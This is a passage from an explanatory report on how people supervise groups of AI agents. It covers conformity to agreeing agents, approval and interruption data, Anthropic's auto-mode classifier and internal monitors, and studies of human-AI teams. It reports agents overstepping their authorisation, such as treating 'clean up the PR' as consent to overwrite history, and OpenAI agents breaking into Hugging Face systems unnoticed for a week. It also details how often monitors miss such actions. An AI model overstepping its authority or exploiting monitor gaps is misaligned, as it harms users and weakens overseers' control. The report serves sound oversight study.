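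Redoing the machine's work can also make the result worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance fell when operators had a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. A warning system with many false alarms also hurts performance, because people learn to respond to it slowly or ignore it.

The same person can trust an aid too little and rely on it too much. The students in the flight simulator underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Lowering their trust further might only have led them to ignore more of the correct instructions, without making them check the gauges. A useful test of a remedy therefore counts both the wrong advice people accept and the right advice they reject. If the clinic manager blocks every message that mentions a doctor's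 name, none of those messages will leak a diagnosis, but some patients will go to the wrong room.

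## How a group of agents influences its one human member

The students in the flight simulator had a single aid, but the clinic manager may get the same recommendation from several agents. Suppose the orchestrator proposes moving all bookings to a new database on Saturday, and the database agent, the booking page's agent and the testing agent all agree. The manager has a vague feeling that something happens at the clinic on Saturdays, but she may still approve the plan for either of two reasons.

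In 1955, the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of social influence. Under informational influence, a person treats the agreement of others as evidence that the group is right, which can be reasonable because others often do know better. Under normative influence, she goes along to fit in or avoid rejection, but wanting to fit in gives her no reason to think the group is right.

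In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged the lengths of lines after several other people, secretly working with Asch, had all given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the wrong answer in 37% of trials on average, according to *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026). The right answer was easy to see, so the group's agreement was poor evidence, and the wish to fit in probably explains much of the effect. The effect peaked with a majority of three and weakened when even one other person sided with the participant (Lee and Lee, 2026, *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*).

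### What agreement among copies is worth

Suppose three agents each judge plans correctly 70% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. So when all three agree, they are right about 93% of the time (0.343/(0.343 + 0.027)). But three copies that always give the same answer are right only 70% of the time, the same as a single agent.

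Most groups of agents probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the agents rely on one shared source in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, with the same 70% accuracy either way. A unanimous group of three is then right about 76% of the time, and a unanimous group of five only about 74%. Five independent judges all agree less often than three do, so agreement among five is more likely to come from the shared source.

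The manager's agents may run on the same model, and they have all read the orchestrator's plan. If the plan wrongly lists the clinic as closed on Saturdays, each agent will check its part of the work against that error.

Agents that see each other's answers can become even less independent. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this as majority sway bias. An agent has the bias if

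Pr(*b* = *m* | *s*) > Pr(*b* = *m* | *s*, no majority influence)

Here *b* is the agent's next belief, *m* is the majority's belief, and *s* is the agent's own evidence. In other words, the agent joins the majority more often than its own evidence justifies. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) tests a similar effect by having language models choose items from a catalogue one after another. In some runs, each model sees how many earlier models recommended each item, and in others it decides alone.

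The other agents can also sway the agent that reports to the person. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies a representative agent that collects the views of other agents and decides on a person's behalf. It examines four things that can make the representative less reliable: conformity, the apparent expertise of other agents, a dominant speaker, and persuasive rhetoric. When an orchestrator tells the manager that everyone agrees, the agreement may reflect any of these.

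### One, three or five agents in a discussion

More agents usually also give more arguments, which have their own effect on the human member. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Asch's experiment to moral dilemmas. A single simulated AI that gave a sentence or two of reasons swayed participants almost as much as six people who all gave the same answer. An AI that gave only its answer had clearly less effect.

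In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) kept the arguments the same to isolate the effect of the number of agents. In their experiment, 94 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. A single agent presented all the arguments, while agents in a group took turns presenting them.

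Participants in the three-agent group moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale when the agents disagreed with them, while those in the one-agent group moved 0.16 points away from it. The five-agent group did not differ significantly from the one-agent group. On one of the two topics, the number of agents made no significant difference.

Felt pressure followed a different pattern. With one agent, 3% of participants reported feeling pressure, compared with 12% with three and 20% with five. Song and colleagues explain the weaker opinion shift with five agents by reactance, which is resistance to persuasion that feels like a threat to one's freedom. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure reactance, and each group had only about 30 people. Participants' accounts do not fit it well either, because the share who said that opposing agents had changed their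 opinion at least somewhat rose from 18% with one agent to 29% with three and 37% with five.

When the agents agreed with them, participants with five agents became more extreme in their existing view by 0.58 points, compared with 0.13 points for those with three agents. The group with one agent, at 0.25 points, did not differ significantly from either.

Some of the pressure came from how the software presented the agents' agreement. A host agent pointed out that the other agents agreed, and two participants said this made them feel like an outsider or the odd one out. Another participant compared the agents to a high-school clique. An orchestrator that reports "all agents support this plan" could have a similar effect on the manager, even if she never reads the agents' messages.

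Participants did not report more informational influence from larger groups. Song and colleagues suggest that people see several agents as one system repeating itself. If so, participants understood that the agents' agreement was weak evidence but still felt pressure from it.

### Panels of imperfect advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba studied questions with a right answer. Their 348 participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want a second date. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind, answering first alone and then again after seeing advice. The comparison of panels of one, three and five AI advisers included 260 of the participants.

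Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple program that makes predictions through a series of tests, rather than a language-model agent. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation from the three factors that mattered most. The researchers chose trees that were each right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases but differed in which cases they got wrong, so their errors probably overlapped less than those of several copies of one model.

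Participants were right in about 64% of cases before they saw any advice. On the income task, average final accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, the median rose from about 64% to 68%. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on either task, and panel size had no significant effect on predictions of reoffending. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a participant who always followed the majority would have been right about 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five.

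Unanimous panels led to overreliance. When all three advisers were wrong, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time on the income task, 42% on reoffending and 32% on dating. When only two of the three were wrong, they kept it 60%, 75% and 65% of the time. Writing down an answer first, one of the remedies for automation bias, therefore gave limited protection against a unanimous panel.

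With five advisers, the size of the majority mattered too. The table shows how often participants abandoned an answer that differed from the majority's.

| Advisers in the majority | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four of five | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three of five | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Participants switched their answers less often when one adviser dissented than when the panel was unanimous. The difference was clear on the reoffending and dating tasks but not significant on income. People were also less likely to accept good advice when an adviser dissented. On reoffending, when participants initially disagreed with the majority, their final answers were right 67% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 37% if one adviser dissented. When the panel split three to two, advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. The researchers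 did not assign the splits, so the cases on which the advisers agreed may have been easier.

In a second study, 88 other participants saw three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These features did not significantly change how accurate people were or how much they relied on the advice.

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that agreement among AI advisers has informational influence when a question has a right answer. Part of their evidence is that, in some groups, people who thought the AI more intelligent or felt more pressure from it changed their answers more often. But only 3 of the 18 correlations they calculated were significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

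### A majority, a lone dissenter and spreading dissent

In one experiment, Lee and Lee had 127 participants each discuss a matter of opinion, such as tipping in restaurants, and a factual claim, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, with three agents running on GPT-4o. For some participants, all three agents opposed their initial view. For others, one agent opposed it and two supported it. For the rest, only one agent opposed it at first, but a second switched to opposing it in the third of four rounds, and the last agent switched in the fourth.

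The arrangement did not significantly affect how far people moved on matters of opinion. On factual claims, people who faced three opponents moved further than those who saw dissent spread, by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations depending on the round. In the last two rounds, they also moved further than people who faced one opponent.

| Participants who switched sides at least once | Three opponents | One opponent | Spreading dissent |
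|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 46% | 26% | 37% |
| Matters of opinion | 12% | 9% | 9% |

None of the differences between the three arrangements in this table was statistically significant. The distance people moved also includes movement away from the agents. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) classifies how opinions moved among the 41 people who faced three agents that all disagreed with them on a factual claim. Ten people moved consistently towards the agents, seven consistently away, and 24 in both directions. A united group therefore unsettled people more clearly than it persuaded them. The agents opposed whatever the participant first believed, so moving towards them could also mean correcting a mistake.

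Participants trusted the agents more when only one opposed them than when all three did. Some dismissed the two supporters as "yes-men" and regarded the dissenter as more independent. By the end of the factual discussions, participants who had seen dissent spread among the agents had gained more confidence than those with one constant opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence, although other participants found it suspicious that agents changed sides without explanation.

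A larger experiment also found that an agent's change of mind can be persuasive. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people chat with an agent that argued for healthier eating. In three of the four conditions, a second agent joined as a fellow listener and at first raised doubts. Participants changed their attitudes more if the second agent was won over halfway through, and less if it never was. If the clinic's testing agent objects to the Saturday move and then withdraws its objection, the manager may be reassured even if the agent only gave in to the others.

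### Vetoing a plan that every agent supports

Suppose the manager's own estimate is that the Saturday plan has a 30% chance of being safe. If three independent agents that are each right 70% of the time support it, she should raise her estimate to about 84%. If the three are effectively copies, she should raise it only to 50%, which is too low for a move that could lose patients' appointments. She therefore needs to know how the agents reached their agreement to decide how much weight to give it.

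Lee and Lee propose that interfaces show whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and mark when they reuse the same evidence. They also suggest requiring outside evidence, not just other agents' views, before an agent changes its view. The manager could also have each agent assess the plan before it sees the others' assessments. But the assessments will still share an error if they all start from the same false statement about Saturdays. The manager would learn more by calling the receptionist, who knows about the monthly Saturday vaccination session, than by getting a fifth agent's approval.

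The manager could also order one agent to argue against every plan. This would break the appearance of unanimity, but the mere fact that the agent objected wouldn't help her judge a plan, because it would object to any plan. The agent would be more useful if it had to name a specific fact that would make the plan fail, such as patients being booked for Saturday, because she could check whether it was true.

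No participant in these experiments was in charge of the agents. Participants received advice or discussed opinions for less than an hour. They had not set the agents' goal, could not stop their work and were not responsible for the result. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) placed people in groups with up to 75% agents, but the people's task was to reach a shared description with a partner.

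A manager's authority over agents could weaken their normative influence on her, because she has less need for their acceptance. It could also make it harder for her to veto their work, because she would be throwing away something she ordered herself. Agents trained to please their users may be more likely to support her bad ideas than to oppose her good ones. The closest evidence on this comes from Song and colleagues, who found that people became more extreme after five agents agreed with them.

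## How people supervise deployed agents

The people in those experiments were not in charge of any agents, but many software developers now are. The programs these developers use record what they approve and when they step in. The companies that sell the agents hold most of these records, so most published figures come from the companies themselves.

### Two sets of records

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the researchers could follow a session from start to finish. The API through which other companies build agents on Claude, Anthropic's language model, covers a wider range of uses, but the researchers couldn't tell which requests belonged to the same job. They therefore individually analysed 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) from the API. Privacy rules kept them from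 reading the underlying records, so Claude did the classifying.

The study measured how long turns lasted in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Only the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

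Turn length rose steadily, without jumping when new models came out. From this, Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Data from the company's own staff provide some further support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and a long turn does not show that the work was good.

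### More auto-approval and more interruptions

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

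Both can be true because the two figures measure different ways of supervising. A user who approves each action is in the loop and can refuse an action when prompted, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, she is on the loop, and interrupting is her main way to correct the agent before it finishes.

This switch could even explain the whole increase, but only if the two kinds of session differ greatly. Let *a* be the share of turns that users interrupt when they approve actions by hand, and *b* the share when they don't. If experience changes nothing else and all sessions have equally many turns, then

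0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 5% and 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* = 9%

which gives *a* = 1% and *b* = 21%. More likely, several things change at once. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks or notice problems sooner. They may also have been different from the start. The approval and interruption figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February averaged about five a day.

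Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more skeptical reading, stressing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and the study doesn't show whether they were watching during those turns.

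### Why agents stop and why people interrupt them

Claude also sorted the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The table shows the most common ones.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
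| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

People mostly interrupted the agent to give it information or because it was wasting their time. Preventing damage does not appear as a separate reason, although some corrections may have prevented some.

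As tasks became more complex, people interrupted Claude Code more often, but the agent's own stops to ask for clarification increased faster. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This is some evidence that agents notice when they lack information. But the study did not check whether the questions were necessary or came at the right moment, and a planning feature in the product may have prompted some of them. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and used its own model to judge why people interrupted that model.

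### Actions seen one at a time

In the records from other companies' agents, Claude classified 80% of tool calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. It classified 73% as having a person in the loop and 0.8%, or about 8,000 in the sample, as irreversible actions. The 73% is an upper limit because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People also seemed less involved in harder work, with a person in the loop for 67% of calls on highly complex tasks and 87% on the simplest.

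The study also scored groups of similar actions for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Automatically sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy but 1.7 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The clinic's program does both kinds of work, and a method that scores actions separately can easily miss the danger of combining them.

The figures cover only Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half the tool calls came from software engineering. The sample consists of single calls, so jobs with many steps count for more. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, and a person may have reviewed the results later without Anthropic being able to see it. Software is also unusually easy to test, so a manager who needs a doctor's help to judge a medical message may not be able to supervise an agent as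 a developer does.

Anthropic advises lawmakers against requiring human approval of every action an agent takes, because experienced users stop working that way. The data support this observation but do not show that these users catch more errors, since the study did not compare outcomes with and without approval of every action.

### What approval is worth

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a rate of 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9% of prompts.

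Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. They may find plans easier to judge, or feel that plans deserve more of their time. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

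Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts, which fits the older research on vigilance and rare errors. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It let through only six that testers had refused.

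The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have been less careful than someone guarding her own patients' records. They also knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. The experiment is good evidence against relying on a long series of prompts, but the 13.6% may not apply to a manager who approves three important actions a day.

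### An automated check in the person's place

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In October, the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

In the version Anthropic first described, agents can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. Most other actions go to a second model, which sees the user's messages and the action. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions. The model first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reconsiders any action it flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software prompts the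 user.

The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as permission. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (pull request) as consent to overwrite the project's history.

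The clinic's reminders would have the same weakness. The instruction "Text every patient a reminder" seems to authorize the message that mentions an HIV test, and the checking model has no more information about shared phones than the orchestrator does.

Sub-agents need extra checks because the orchestrator's instructions look to them like messages from the user, so anything the orchestrator has added appears to be authorised. Auto mode therefore examines a task when the orchestrator hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's own words. It examines the sub-agent's actions again when the result comes back, but then it only attaches a warning.

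Anthropic reports that auto mode also leads to less harm in real use. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work, and because a model graded the harm.

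Willison (2026), the programmer who reported on Summer Yue's inbox, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that its check let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes and acknowledges that the check is arguably a step back for someone who reads every request carefully.

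### One engineer and 64 agents

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and in May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 50 workflows run over 11 days. Each was a loop in which one agent did a piece of work, at least two others searched it for errors, and an agent then fixed them. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each, or 64 agents.

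Sumner could not have read everything the agents wrote, since the final change added 1,009,272 lines in 11 days, or about 64 lines a minute around the clock, so he concentrated on the process. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, looked over the resulting guide, and tried the procedure on 3 of the 1,448 files. During the run he read samples of the output, and when he found a problem, he had Claude change the workflow that produced the code.

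The first problem came about two minutes into the full run, when agents sharing one folder were using commands that set aside or discarded each other's unfinished work. Sumner had the workflow forbid these commands, then divided the agents among four copies of the project.

He got around the usual limit on how many agents one person can supervise by supervising four loops instead of 64 agents. He could do this because Bun already had automated tests, with more than a million checks, that worked for either language. He confirmed that the tests were really running and merged the new version only when all of them passed. The clinic manager has no such tests because the booking program doesn't exist yet.

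The tests and reviewers still missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known ones that the translation introduced, all since fixed. One came from a placeholder number that an agent had entered, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. The placeholder stayed in the code, and Bun crashed on some large projects.

This account comes from Sumner, who works for the company that sells the model. Willison checked one part of it and found signs that his own copy of Claude Code was already running on the new version. "One engineer" is a slight simplification, because Anthropic's *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the announcement of a talk by Sumner, credits his team.

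### Agents inside the laboratories

Anthropic runs agents on a much larger scale in its own research. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports the company's figures for August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were at work on its most-used internal platform at any time. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system examines the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a person.

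People therefore see about one in 2,000 flagged records, selected by the software. A low blocking rate may mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is lenient, and the figures alone are not enough to tell which. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces that outside evaluators will get access to verify the company's safety practices.

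Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The estimate comes from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic found no area of the work in which Claude operates without people.

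By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human labour, and a growing number of its researchers ran four or more agents at once, according to company figures reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). But OpenAI also reported that, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successful ones had needed at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (in Ukrainian).

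A later OpenAI assessment counts all attempted tasks instead of only successful ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 13% in March. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the share rose from 23% to 46%. About two-thirds of the longer tasks still failed or required a person. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the company warns that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

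### Owners and spectators

In some agent communities, most of the people only watch. AI Village, which the organisation Sage started in April 2025, gives several agents a computer each, a shared chat and a common goal, and lets the public watch their screens. For the first goal, four agents had to choose a charity and raise money for it, and they raised about $2,000. The organisers chose the goal and the models and could end the run. At that stage, viewers could also write in the chat, and a good suggestion could change the result, so it is hard to say how much the agents achieved alone.

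Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, divided control differently. Each agent had a human owner, who could write its standing instructions, tell it what to post and switch it off, but had no power over anyone else's agent. Officially, other people could only read the site. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the software Yue used.

Visitors to Moltbook could not tell how much of the conversation came from people. In *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), the security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way of verifying that an "agent" was an AI. Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) looked for human influence in the timing of posts, because OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals when left alone and an owner's prompts disrupt that pattern. None of the famous episodes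 it traced clearly began with an agent acting alone. Irregular timing is only indirect evidence of human influence, but visitors were probably seeing the results of other people's instructions more often than they realised.

### Finding out a week later

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

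The people in charge of the agents thus learned what had happened about a week after it began, and after the victim had made it public. In the earlier formula for harm before a stop takes effect, nearly all the delay was in noticing, so a faster stop button would have made no difference. Investigators could later study the messages the agents had exchanged, but nobody had acted on that evidence in time.

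One incident cannot show how common such delays are. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring.

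## Whether human participation improves results

Records of deployed agents show when people approve, interrupt and stop them, but not whether this improves the work. To find out, researchers have to run the same tasks with and without human help. The answer depends on what they compare the human-agent team with.

### Three comparisons

Suppose patients can send the clinic messages through the booking page, and someone has to sort them into urgent and not urgent. The receptionist alone gets 70% right, an agent alone 90%, and the receptionist with the agent's advice 85%. The team does better than the receptionist alone, which researchers call human augmentation. But it lacks human–AI synergy, which requires a team to beat the better of its two members, because it does worse than the agent alone.

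A team that beats only the AI does not show synergy either. If the agent got only 60% right and the team 68%, the team would beat the agent but do worse than the receptionist working alone.

The clinic should choose the comparison that matches its options. If the law requires a person to sort the messages, the clinic needs to know about augmentation, or whether the receptionist does better with the agent than alone. If the agent could do the job alone, the clinic needs to know whether adding the receptionist improves the results enough to justify her time.

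Some arithmetic shows how a sensible person can make a good agent's results worse. If the two make their errors independently, both are right about 63% of messages, only the agent is right about 27%, and only the receptionist is right about 7%. The team's accuracy is

accuracy = *b* + *s* × *d*

where *b* is the share of cases in which both are right, *d* is the share in which exactly one is right, and *s* is how often the team then picks the right answer. With 0.85 = 0.63 + *s* × 0.34, *s* is about 0.65. The receptionist settles disagreements better than a coin toss would, but always siding with the agent would have been right in 79% of them (0.27/0.34). To beat the agent, she would have to do better than that. If the two were equally accurate, anything above 50% would be enough.

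### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. All the papers reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis expresses each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

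| Comparison | Average difference (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in tasks that involved deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in tasks that involved creating | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – when the person alone was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – when the AI alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

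Like the receptionist with her agent, the average team did better than the person alone but worse than its better member alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.64 would raise an average person working alone to about the 74th percentile, and one of −0.23 would lower the better member to about the 41st.

Decision tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options, while creative tasks involved producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creative tasks was not significantly different from zero, but it differed significantly from the result for decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work, people may supply the ideas and AI can fill in routine detail. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments divided the work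 in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to show whether this helps.

Whether the people or the AI did better alone mattered more. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people worked on several tasks with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the advice, which was still worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the advice, which was better than either alone.

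The formula can be used to estimate how often the team chose correctly when the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right, again assuming that errors are independent and that the final answer always comes from one or the other. For hotel reviews, the team chose the right answer about 60% of the time, while always trusting the AI would have achieved 69%. In the same situation with birds, the team chose the right answer about 86% of the time, while people who always trusted themselves would have achieved 61%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it cannot. The receptionist might therefore add more by checking the clinic's opening hours, which she knows well, than by checking the code.

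Comparing a team with its better member sets a demanding standard, because a clinic, for example, may not know beforehand which member is better. Researchers identify the better member from measured scores, and the higher of two imprecise scores is more likely to include some luck. The experiments also differed enormously, so the average may not predict how a particular team will perform. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so few resembled an agent society that works on its own with occasional human intervention.

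### Did the participants have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) object in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of these experiments gave people no way to find out when the AI was wrong. They re-examined all 74 papers and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice. Only 10 papers included any condition with outcome feedback, in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

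Teams with feedback did slightly better than their better member (*g* = 0.12), and teams without it did slightly worse (−0.17). Neither effect was clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differed from each other was tentative. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice. Teams with explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than their better member (−0.31), while teams with both tended to do better (0.30), though that estimate was uncertain. Explanations may help only if people can find out how often the explained answers are wrong.

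None of the papers compared similar participants with and without feedback in the same experiment, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. The pattern still held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the factors in the original analysis. In the three studies for which they had results from individual trials, participants learned to follow a better AI only when they had informative signals.

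A manager who works with the same agents for months has more time to learn than someone who judges 30 cases, but the feedback she gets may be worse. She finds out about a wrong text message only if a patient complains, perhaps weeks later, and she may never know that she blocked a good one. Berger and colleagues expect delayed or noisy feedback to hinder learning.

### A benchmark with simulated people

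*HAS-BENCH*, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, represents people and agents as nodes in the same graph. It tests agents on 397 whole tasks in retail, telecoms, airline service, coding, research and bargaining. Five language models attempted the tasks alone and then in "equal partnership" with a simulated person, who could answer questions, comment on drafts and approve actions. The simulated person never worked alone, so the results only compare the team with the AI alone.

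| Model | Success alone | Success with a simulated person | Change in points | Failed tasks rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 36% | +16.9 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10% | 24% | +13.7 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% | 21% | +8.9 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 20% | +2.5 | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Under 1% | Under 1% | −0.2 | Under 1% |

These figures are averages over the six areas. The success rate rose by 8.4 points across the models, but unevenly. GPT-4.1's success in research rose from 13% to 67%, while in airline service it fell from 16% to 10%. Llama, the smallest model, couldn't turn human input into working results. In coding, the simulated person took 41% of the steps, yet Llama delivered relevant output in only 36% of tasks. In research, Claude Sonnet 4 delivered a proposal in 87% of tasks but made little use of the person, and none of its proposals passed.

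On 35 tasks in which certain actions required human authorisation, safety rose by an average of 26.9 points when agents had a person available. Wu and colleagues counted a task as safe if the agent took none of these actions without approval. An agent working alone had nobody to approve its actions, so it failed whenever it took one of them, even if the action was correct. The result shows that agents with a person available often obtained permission first, but not how much harm the person's judgement would have prevented.

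### More initiative, and different kinds of help

In a further test with GPT-4.1, the simulated person also volunteered information. Success rose from 52% to 63% in coding and from 67% to 70% in research. Compared with equal partnership, 27 tasks went from failure to success and 13 went from success to failure.

| | Tasks | Failed tasks that were rescued | Successful tasks that were broken |
|---|---|---|---|
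| Coding | 115 | 19 of 55 (35%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Research | 30 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

On research tasks, the additional help fixed most of the failures but caused nearly as many new ones, for a net gain of one task. Wu and colleagues attribute the new failures to input that came too early, repeated what the agent already knew or distracted it. The simulated person spoke once, at a fixed point in the conversation, so the test cannot show how well a person who chose when to speak would have done. Each task also ran only once per setting, and some results might have changed in a second run even without extra help.

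The best kind of help also depended on the task. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only one channel of help at a time and counted how many of its earlier failures it now solved. When the task had hidden requirements, answering the agent's questions worked best, fixing 29% of failures, compared with 17% for comments on its output. When several people's wishes conflicted, comments fixed 35% and answers 18%. For the authorisation tasks, only the power to approve or block actions worked reliably. It made all of them safe, compared with 51% for answers alone and 54% for comments alone.

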